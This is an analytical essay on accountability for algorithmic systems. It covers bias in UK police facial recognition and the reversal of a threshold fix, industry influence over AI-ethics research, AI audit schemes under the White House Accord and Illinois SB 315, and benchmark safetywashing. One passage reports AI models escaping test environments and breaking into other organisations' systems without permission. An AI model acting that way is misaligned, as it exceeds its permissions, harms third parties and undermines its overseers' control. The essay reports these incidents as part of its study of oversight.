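The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the tests in the winter of 2023, alongside work "to significantly increase" searching. It chose the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results for the software police were using, made by the German company Cognitec. This test measured the task police use the software for, whereas Gender Shades, the audit that came before most of the American bans, tested gender classifiers.

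The researchers recruited 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. They took custody-style pictures of the volunteers and also photographed them with phones and ordinary cameras, indoors and outdoors. They placed the custody-style pictures among about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, black and white people and of men and women.

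In 3,513 searches, the database included the volunteer's picture, and the software was supposed to find it. In another 3,914, the researchers left that picture out, so any match was false, as it would be in a search for a thief whom police have never arrested.

Police can set a threshold so that the software lists only faces with a similarity score above it. The table shows the results at five thresholds. The last three columns group the false matches by the race of the person in the search image.

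| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

Suppose police run 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and 1,000 for people who are not. At a threshold of 0.90, they miss 81 people in the first group and get no false matches in the second. At 0.80, they miss 10, but 27 searches return a false match. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 finds another 8 people and adds about 300 false matches.

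Women account for most of the racial gap. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for black women gave a false match 9.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for black men and 0.1 per cent for white women. Newspapers reported that the rate for black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is unreliable because the 168 white volunteers account for only about 1,600 of the searches. At the overall white rate of 0.04 per cent, the white figures must rest on about one false match. But chance is very unlikely to explain the gap itself, which is also clear at 0.70, where false matches are common in every group and the rates are 71.6 per cent for black women and 14.9 per cent for white women.

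A false match harms a lookalike in the database, usually of the same race and sex, rather than the person in the search image. The lookalike may become a suspect. Raising the threshold protects them, but some differences between groups remain. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found 98 per cent of the Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of the white ones and 87 per cent of the black ones. A miss does little harm to the person police are looking for, though it may matter to the victim of the crime.

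### The threshold goes up and comes down

The bias was already partly known by 2024. Home Office tests in 2022 had found more false positives for women than for men, and differences by race, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. They investigated for the Guardian and Liberty Investigates, the journalism unit of the civil liberties group Liberty, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces.

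After hearing the laboratory's findings in September 2024, the council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. The council accepts in its documents that the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias", but forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. The council reversed its decision the following month.

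At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56 to 14 per cent means about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match each month. The published figures don't show how many of those lost matches were right, so the effect on investigations is unknown. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7 per cent of the true matches. Real police images are often blurred or taken from a bad angle, which lowers the scores of true matches, so the forces may well have lost many good leads. A large share of the lost matches may also have been false. The council could have checked a few hundred of them to see how many led to the right person, but it has not published any such check.

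The Home Office and the council also refused to say which threshold police now use. But according to the Home Office's summary, the software finds the right person in more than 99 per cent of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 and below reach that rate, and the bias is large at those thresholds. The Home Office said that the software was more likely to list some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", but if its own figure is right, those circumstances probably included ordinary use.

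Officials relied on people to catch the errors. A trained operator has to check each possible match, and an investigator then reviews it and looks for other evidence before acting. The council's documents record no wrongful arrests from these searches up to November 2025, although nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake. According to DIGIT, the police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces locally, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". Pete Fussey, who had independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

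Almost nobody outside the police and the Home Office could ask that question at the time. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it sooner. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in April 2025, half a year after the council lowered the threshold again, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" custody searches and to run one before closing an investigation.

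### A replacement with no errors in the laboratory

In December 2025 the Home Office published the test results and announced that it had bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory had tested it on the same volunteers and reported the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Idemia's scores use a different scale. The lowest score for a true match was 3981 and the highest for a false one was 3051, so with any threshold between them the software found every volunteer and matched nobody wrongly, whatever their race, sex or age.

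The new algorithm has a smaller racial gap than Cognitec's software even when police set it badly. At a threshold where about 2 per cent of searches give a false match, its rates are 1.5 per cent for white people and 2.4 per cent for black people, compared with 0.04 and 5.5 per cent for Cognitec's software at a similar overall rate. At lower thresholds, the new algorithm's rates are still highest for black women, but the racial differences are small enough to be due to chance.

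The system may not match its perfect test score in real use, because the volunteers' faces were sharp and large in the frame, which suspects' faces often are not, and the database was about a hundredth of the size of the real one. With no false matches in 3,914 searches, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,300. A database 100 times larger gives each search roughly 100 times as many chances of a false match, so the test result is compatible with a false match in up to 8 per cent of real searches. The actual rate is probably much lower, especially near the top of the range, but police will have to measure it on their own images.

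They will also need to keep the threshold in the right range, but nothing yet requires them to. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia results says that policing can consider later changes to the settings "as a matter of operational policy". The council used this kind of discretion to reverse the fix in 2024.

Police could have had better software earlier. The Cognitec version they used dates from 2020, and the company has since updated it several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office planned to test Idemia's algorithm early in 2026. In November it said forces could start using it "from next year".

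### What the inspectors found

When the Home Office published the tests, it said that police training and procedures protected the public from the bias, and it asked the police inspectorate to check. The official name for these searches is retrospective facial recognition (RFR). The inspectorate reported on 11 November 2026, on custody searches only, and found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes this and other findings. Some investigators did too little checking before acting on a possible match, and in a small number of cases their reliance on the software led to "inappropriate investigative action". Users had also uploaded blurred images or images with several faces.

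These findings matter more than another measurement of the algorithm would, because police chiefs could defend the lower threshold as long as people reliably weeded out the false matches. As in the Detroit arrests, human checking was weakest where it was most needed. The inspectors found that people did not always catch false matches, and that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

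CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. The police chiefs' documents gave 56 per cent for the period before they raised the threshold. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the rise does not suggest that forces have returned to a stricter setting. Police also did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why.

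### Live cameras and the government's plan

The laboratory had separately tested the software behind the live cameras for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, says that at some settings the software's accuracy does not differ significantly between groups. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live cameras after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

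Even so, police use of the cameras has grown quickly. Police deployed them 613 times between 2015 and late September 2025, and 463 of those deployments were in 2024 and 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). The government has since spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors reported, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) set out the government's plans for both kinds of facial recognition. A new watchdog will oversee police use and could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Police technology will have to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new law will require police to use facial recognition proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, so that live cameras go only where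 officers think wanted people may be. Shops and other businesses will get their own code.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he said it left open how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a particular use is acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. The answers should be in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote.

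Compulsory testing would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, because the Home Office had already commissioned an independent test that found the bias and showed how to reduce it. The failure came afterwards, when police chiefs privately decided that keeping the leads mattered more than reducing the bias. A watchdog could prevent a repeat if it set the threshold itself, or at least made police publish the threshold and justify any change. The Home Office did not say in its announcement whether the watchdog will have either power. Without them, testing may only give police permission to use face searches, as Virginia's accuracy standard did.

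### What equal accuracy would leave unanswered

After the reversal became public, Charlie Whelton of Liberty (2025) called on the government to stop the rollout of facial recognition until there were proper safeguards, including transparency and meaningful oversight. Liberty's demand would stand even if a new algorithm removed the bias, because the algorithm would provide neither transparency nor oversight. The police chiefs' decision shows why a campaigner would want both.

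Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, objects to live cameras however well they work. In Big Brother Watch (2023), Madeleine Stone called them "suspicionless mass surveillance that turns us into walking ID cards". On this view, a camera that recognises everyone equally well still checks thousands of people whom police have no reason to suspect. Silkie Carlo, the group's director, compared the cameras to DNA checkpoints on the high street, which she said the public would never accept.

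The Home Office's own example shows that this objection has little to do with accuracy. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 of them for breaching their conditions. The software had also correctly identified the other 79 as people on the register. Many people will think those stops were worthwhile and others will not, and the software's error rate cannot settle that disagreement.

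The DNA comparison fits custody searches poorly, because police start from a crime and search for one person. The relevant questions are whose photographs police keep and whom they look for. *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, by Wilding and Milmo, reported that the database includes large numbers of people whom police arrested but never charged, and the inspectors found photographs that forces should have deleted. Only people in the database can be falsely matched, so deleting those photographs would completely protect the people in them from false matches, whatever algorithm police use.

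The laboratory also calculated how the people ranked first in false matches would vary with whom police search for, using a threshold of 0.70. If police searched equally often for each combination of race and sex, 37 per cent of these people would be black women and 4 per cent white men. If searches followed arrest figures instead, the shares with the same software would be 9 and 29 per cent. So if police search for black suspects more often than they should, an algorithm with equal error rates will still put too many black people on its lists.

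Most campaigners have also joined the debate over the new law. In June 2026 digital rights groups wrote to the Home Office setting out what they called the "minimum, necessary" protections the law should contain, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). These groups would prefer much less facial recognition, or none, but they asked for limits they might get.

### The case against a ban

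Asress Gikay, who teaches law at Brunel University of London, thinks even people who mainly want good regulation should oppose a ban or moratorium. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026), he argues that legislators need evidence from real use to write good rules, and that bans prevent anyone from collecting it. He writes that the bans campaigners proposed in Britain would have prevented both the independent audits for bias and the more than 900 arrests of wanted people that police made in a year with live cameras. He adds that campaigners once opposed CCTV, which police now consider indispensable.

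Gikay proposes legal thresholds for each police use of facial recognition, which would rule it out for some minor offences. He would also require independent approval for the most intrusive deployments. He wants an oversight body that can set and enforce standards, and a single place for people to complain.

The custody searches support only part of this argument. The laboratory found the bias with volunteers and stored photographs, and could have run the same test during a moratorium. But people could learn only from real use that some investigators mistake a possible match for evidence or upload blurred pictures.

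Gikay also assumes that someone will act on what is learned from real use. Police had been searching custody photographs by face for about ten years when the Home Office commissioned the tests, and within weeks police chiefs reversed the main change made in response. An oversight body of the kind he proposes might have stopped them, so the episode supports creating one more than it supports trusting that experience will lead to good rules without one.

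### Whether the fix caused the expansion

Facial recognition has spread in Britain while the government promised to make it fairer, but the new algorithm cannot have caused most of the growth. Wilding and Milmo reported that searches of custody photographs had already risen by 330 per cent in a single year. All such searches since then have used the old software. The camera vans use different software, and police had used live cameras more than 600 times before the Home Office published the Idemia results.

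There is better evidence that officials saw reassurance as a condition of further growth. The Home Office commissioned the bias tests alongside its work to increase searching. Its December 2025 consultation paper said that existing law did not give police the "confidence to use" the technology "at a significantly greater scale", according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The test results came out on the same day as that paper, along with plans to spend more. This suggests that officials meant fairness tests and new rules to make expansion easier, but not that ministers would have held back without them. Essex, where police stopped using live cameras, may provide clearer evidence. If they bring the cameras back because the software has passed a new assessment, that would show a technical fix leading police to resume use.

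The critics' explanation, legitimation, explains little about the period from September 2024 to December 2025. Police kept the biased setting, but secrecy protected the system. The public had heard of neither the bias nor the fix, so the fix could not have made the system look acceptable. The explanation fits much better after December 2025. The Home Office responded to the disclosure by pointing to an algorithm that no force was using yet, and police kept searching with the old one. A year later they are still using it, although they could have raised the threshold again at any time without new software.

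## Language models: dismissed critics, industry funding and outside audits

Britain's Home Office wanted police to run more face searches, and it also commissioned the tests that found those searches biased. Technology companies are in a similar position when they employ researchers to study the harm their own products may do. In the winter of 2020–21, two of the best-known of these researchers lost their jobs at Google after a dispute over a paper on large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. These models learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word.

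### What "Stochastic Parrots" proposed

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models could be too big. It objected partly to the energy used in training, citing an estimate that developing a single large model, including an automated search for its best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year.

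They also argued that a bigger collection of text is not necessarily more representative. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Engineers had cleaned another collection by deleting every page that contained any of about 400 words, mostly related to sex, which probably removed many pages by gay and transgender people.

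The title compares a language model to a parrot because, in the authors' view, it strings together likely words without reference to their meaning. People still disagree about whether that is true of newer models, but the paper's recommendations don't depend on the answer.

Several of the recommendations were technical fixes. Developers should report how much energy they use, choose their training text deliberately and document where it came from. Gebru had led earlier work on datasheets, which document data, and her colleague Margaret Mitchell had led work on model cards, which document finished models. Other recommendations were structural. Before starting, developers should ask who would benefit from a model and who would be harmed by it, and be prepared to drop the plan. The field should also put more effort into research that does not need ever larger models. Gebru and her co-authors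 asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, who may lose their islands to the sea, to suffer the environmental effects of English-language models when nobody was building comparable ones in their language, Dhivehi.

One recommendation, that developers collect only as much text as they had budgeted to document, combined a technical fix (documentation) with a limit on size. A company that followed it would have had to build smaller models or spend far more on describing its data. Large developers now publish model cards or longer "system cards" for most new models, but they did not accept the limit and went on training with collections that nobody could document properly. Critics of technical fixes would expect this, since the companies adopted the part of the advice that didn't require them to change their plans.

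### Two departures from Google

Gebru, who had co-written the Gender Shades audit, led Google's Ethical AI team with Mitchell. In November 2020, after she and her co-authors had submitted the paper to the conference now called FAccT, managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had objected and on what grounds, and wrote that if the company would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed a group of colleagues. In the email she complained about Google's treatment of women and minorities and told them that their work on diversity was making no difference.

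On 2 December Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and said her email was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had arrived for internal review one day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of her team replied that Google enforced the two-week rule unevenly. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter of protest.

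Both sides agree that Gebru had offered to leave on certain terms and that Google ended her job sooner than she proposed, so the disagreement over whether she resigned is partly about wording. Google's reason for stopping the paper matters more for the wider dispute. Dean complained that the paper left out relevant research, a common objection from reviewers that authors usually answer with a revision. The paper passed the conference's own peer review. Later that month Reuters reported that Google had begun reviewing papers on "sensitive topics" and that a manager had told researchers on another paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone". That instruction is stronger evidence of interference than anything in the argument over Gebru's resignation, because it concerned the content of research rather than anyone's conduct.

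Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Press reports said she had used a program to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity, and about what she called the firing of Gebru. Both accounts could be true. Google never published the findings of its investigation into Gebru's exit, but it announced changes to how it handled departures and diversity.

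The dispute affected other researchers' funding too. FAccT suspended its sponsorship arrangement with Google. Luke Stark, who had compared facial recognition to plutonium, turned down a $60,000 research award from the company. Mitchell moved to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. She wanted researchers to be able to study AI's harms without a technology company's approval. The institute still depends on donors, and its starting budget was tiny compared with the budgets of the companies it studies.

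### How much of the field industry pays for

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, which for decades paid for research that drew attention away from the link between smoking and cancer. They searched the published CVs and web pages of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from large technology companies.

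| | Funded directly by large technology companies | Also counting student funding and past jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All faculty with known funding | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those who had written on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages leave out everyone whose funding the researchers could not trace. If none of those people had taken industry money, the 52 per cent would fall to 29. The last column also counts a summer job from years ago the same as a current grant. Even so, a panel of AI ethics experts with no ties to the industry would have been hard to assemble from these four departments.

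*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) examined the same question at the field's main conference, where companies sponsor the event and employ or fund people who publish there. The paper drew on medicine and public health, where researchers have long worried about manufacturers paying for evaluations of their own products.

Medicine also has a measure of how industry ties affect results, which AI accountability research lacks. A 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh combined many comparisons of drug and device studies and found that studies sponsored by a manufacturer were 27 per cent more likely to report favourable results. The studies of AI research count ties but cannot show how many conclusions would have been different without them. Ties do not decide everything, since Gebru worked for Microsoft when she published the company's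 error rates in Gender Shades.

Meredith Whittaker thinks academics depend on technology companies for more than grants. She worked at Google for more than a decade, co-founded the AI Now Institute and helped to organise a walkout of Google employees in 2018. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argued that most progress in AI since 2012 came from data and computing power that a few companies had accumulated, and that academics who want to work on the newest systems must therefore rent or borrow these resources from those companies. A professor with no grant from Google may still need its cloud service, or permission to test its model. Whittaker compared this dependence with the influence of military money on American science during the Cold War. She also criticised a plan for a national computing service for researchers, because the government would probably have leased it from the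 same firms.

Later figures support her description. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies had built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010. This dependence limits some research much more than other research. ProPublica needed court records to test COMPAS, and the auditors of the American hospital score needed one hospital's cooperation. But outsiders can study how a developer trains a new model only if the developer allows it.

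### Does the field undermine its own aims?

Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald were harsher in *CounterFAccTual* (2022), which they presented at FAccT itself. They argued that the field concentrates on system design, although whether people get justice depends mostly on what happens later, when an institution uses the system and someone has to deal with the results. They also criticised "metadata maximalism", their term for the belief that enough documentation about data and models will take care of context. A datasheet may warn that a model works badly for some group, but the warning helps only if an official, a court or a customer has the power and resources to act on it.

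The AI Now Institute's 2023 report, which warned against relying on audits, quotes their claim that this work "channels moral energy away from more fundamental reforms". They thought it also kept people from asking whether a system that did its task perfectly would be just.

Their first argument fits the earlier cases well. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia, detectives in Detroit and police chiefs in Britain changed what a system did in practice, and no model card could have prevented it. The claim about moral energy is harder to accept because it assumes that researchers who write datasheets would otherwise have campaigned for something larger. The careers of Gebru and Mitchell suggest the opposite. They had helped invent this kind of documentation, and then lost their jobs in a dispute over a paper on whether to build larger models at all.

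Elettra Bietti had already defended ethics work against being dismissed entirely in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She argued that companies had used the language of ethics to avoid regulation, for example by setting up advisory boards with no power, and that many critics had then started to treat ethics as only this kind of self-regulation. Bietti thought both sides had reduced moral philosophy to a tool, when it is a way of working out what is wrong with a practice and what should replace it. Critics need moral philosophy too, because someone who says that a perfectly accurate bail score would still be unjust is making a moral argument and has to give reasons for it.

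Bietti defends ethics as a form of reasoning, but that defense doesn't show that a company's ethics team reasons freely or that managers listen to it. Showing that would require evidence of what happens to the company's products.

Managers at Twitter did listen. In 2020 users noticed that its software for cropping photographs seemed to prefer white faces to black ones. The company's own researchers audited it on pairs of faces and found a fairly small bias, a difference from equal treatment of 4 per cent in favour of white people and 8 per cent in favour of women. In May 2021 Twitter announced that it had largely stopped using the software, instead of adjusting it, and would let people see how a picture would look before they posted it. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, wrote that cropping was "a decision best made by people". In another case from 2020, according to Reuters, Google's own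 cloud business considered helping a financial firm decide whom to lend to, but turned the work down after an internal ethics review because the software might repeat existing biases.

These examples count against the view that such teams are only for show. But automatic cropping earned Twitter little, and the lender was one possible customer. Google, by contrast, was already using language models in its search engine when Gebru and her co-authors questioned the models' size. The study of 43 disputes over AI found that outside campaigns also succeed more easily when the target loses little by giving in. Insiders can lose their influence quickly, too. The AI Now Institute notes that Twitter's ethics team was eliminated after Elon Musk took over in 2022, and that Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023.

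### The audits due under the Accord and in Illinois

Because companies can dismiss employees, the obvious alternative is an outside auditor. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page voluntary agreement. Each company is supposed to monitor what its most advanced models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. It should also make sure that its models do not break into other computer systems. Under the accord, an internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports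 and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The clause about computer systems follows recent disclosures by AI companies. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December. The companies have now agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An auditor may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to test against, and the company will write those standards itself. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The commitment on boards is even weaker. Each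 company "will aim to have" its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that from 2028 these companies must publish and follow a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. An auditor then checks every year whether each company has complied with the act and has adequate internal controls to ensure compliance.

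| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Timing | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Yearly audits from 1 January 2028 |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the company's safety controls work | Whether the company complies with the act, including its own framework |
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company |
| Who gets the report | A committee of the board | Two state offices, and the public in redacted form |
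| If the result is bad | The committee is to see that the company fixes the problem | The report lists each failure; the attorney general can sue |

Illinois has avoided some of the mistakes New York City made with hiring software. A developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so it cannot keep a bad result to itself, although it can black out parts of the report. The auditor must explain every way the company fell short. But the company still decides much of what it will be held to, because it writes the framework and sets the level at which a model's abilities count as dangerous.

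The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or to destroy property worth more than $1 billion. It must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A language model that rejected black job applicants across the country would not count, nor would one that helped police arrest the wrong people one at a time, so these audits do not cover the kinds of harm in the earlier cases.

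A failed audit can stop very little directly, and nobody could use one to order a company to withhold a model. Under the Accord, the company's own board decides what happens next. In Illinois, the remedy that Levi and colleagues describe is a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. A damning report could still frighten customers, or give legislators a reason to pass something stronger, as reformers say audits often do.

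### Auditors whom the client chooses

SB 315 describes its auditor as an independent third party, but the developer hires the auditor, so in the terms used here the audit is second-party. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must also be competent and know enough about the technical side of AI safety. But even an expert auditor has a reason to be lenient if they hope the developer will rehire them the next year.

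The Accord is even vaguer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then give them a favourable report. New York's much-criticised law on hiring software forbids this. The gap Desai describes is real, though her own firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them.

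The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had someone else repeat a sample of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

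Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Under the new one, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report wrongly that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the client. A chimney reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about a model's safety will be. Still, the result strongly supports reformers who say that audits can work, and it gives reason to worry about both of the American schemes, which leave the choice of auditor with the company.

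Supporters of the schemes prefer to compare them with accountancy. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that big accounting firms stake their reputations on every set of accounts they approve. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The coalition advised legislators on the Illinois bill, so it is partly defending its own work.

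Andersen is an awkward example because the risk to its reputation did not stop it from approving the accounts of Enron, which had paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting in 2000. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a regulator for auditors and forbidding them to sell many other services to the companies they audit. Financial auditors also have detailed accounting rules to apply. The Illinois act tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but few standards for the safety of advanced AI models are generally accepted. The law "describes a profession that does not exist", according to the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026).

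The Transparency Coalition reports that California will keep a register of AI auditors and bar anyone not on it from offering audits, while a state commission in Virginia is working out how to license auditors. Registration could keep out incompetent firms, but a developer could still pick the most lenient firm on the register.

### Safety scores that rise by themselves

Even a competent and independent auditor would need something to measure. Developers often report results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions meant to test qualities such as a model's truthfulness. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, asked whether these benchmarks measure anything other than a model's general capability.

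They first gave each of several dozen models a single capability score. To do this they took the models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the weighted average that captures the most variation between models. One such average captured about three-quarters of it. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed:

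ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Suppose there are five models and two safety benchmarks.

| Model | Rank by capability | Rank on benchmark X | Rank on benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
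| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

For X the squared differences add up to 2, which gives a correlation of 0.9. For Y they add up to 14, which gives a correlation of 0.3. A company that trains a bigger model can expect a better score on X without doing any work on safety.

Many real benchmarks resembled X in tracking capability, with a correlation of about 0.8 for a well-known test of truthfulness and for another of moral judgement. The result could depend heavily on the formula. One measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had little connection with capability, while another, which also rewards correct answers, followed it almost exactly. More capable models did worse on a test that penalises knowledge useful for making weapons, because they had more of it.

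A benchmark with a high correlation can still be meaningful. If a bigger model produces fewer falsehoods, its users are better off, whatever the reason. But it is a problem when a company presents the improvement as the result of safety work, or when an auditor accepts it as evidence that particular controls are effective. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to report the correlation for every new safety benchmark and to concentrate on problems that do not shrink as models improve. This is a technical response to a form of legitimation, and auditors could adopt it at once. Under the Accord, they could give more weight to whether a model tries to break out of a test environment than to a general truthfulness score.

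### Power that an audit leaves in place

Many structural critics see the companies' size and influence as the harm, so a model that passes every test would not satisfy them. In *Artificial Power* (2025), Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued that a few firms were using AI to gain more control over work, public services and the economy. They called for stronger enforcement of competition law, worker organising, and rules that put the burden of proof on companies. The institute has since published a toolkit for people who want states and towns to stop the spread of data centres. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety framework has no reason to consider these concerns.

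The institute had raised a more practical doubt in its 2023 report. It noted that Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audited HireVue, said she would never audit Facebook because the harms were too spread out for any simple template. A general-purpose language model has at least as many uses as a social network. Illinois and the White House have made auditing these models manageable by asking about only a few kinds of disaster.

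Reformers have a good reply about those disasters. None of the companies wants its models to break into other people's computers, just as the hospitals that used the biased risk score did not want to overlook sick patients. When a company and the public want the same result, a fix can do a lot of good without changing who owns the system. Waiting for the companies to lose their power before checking their controls would leave everyone exposed.

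The Accord also provides some of the better evidence for displacement, because officials openly offered voluntary checks in place of binding rules. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Donald Trump said the firms should police themselves and called the agreement morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

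Binding rules might not have come even without the Accord, because the administration already opposed them. The Accord even says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Its audits served as a substitute for regulation, but Illinois made audits compulsory by law, despite what Levi and colleagues call strong opposition from the administration to state laws of this kind.

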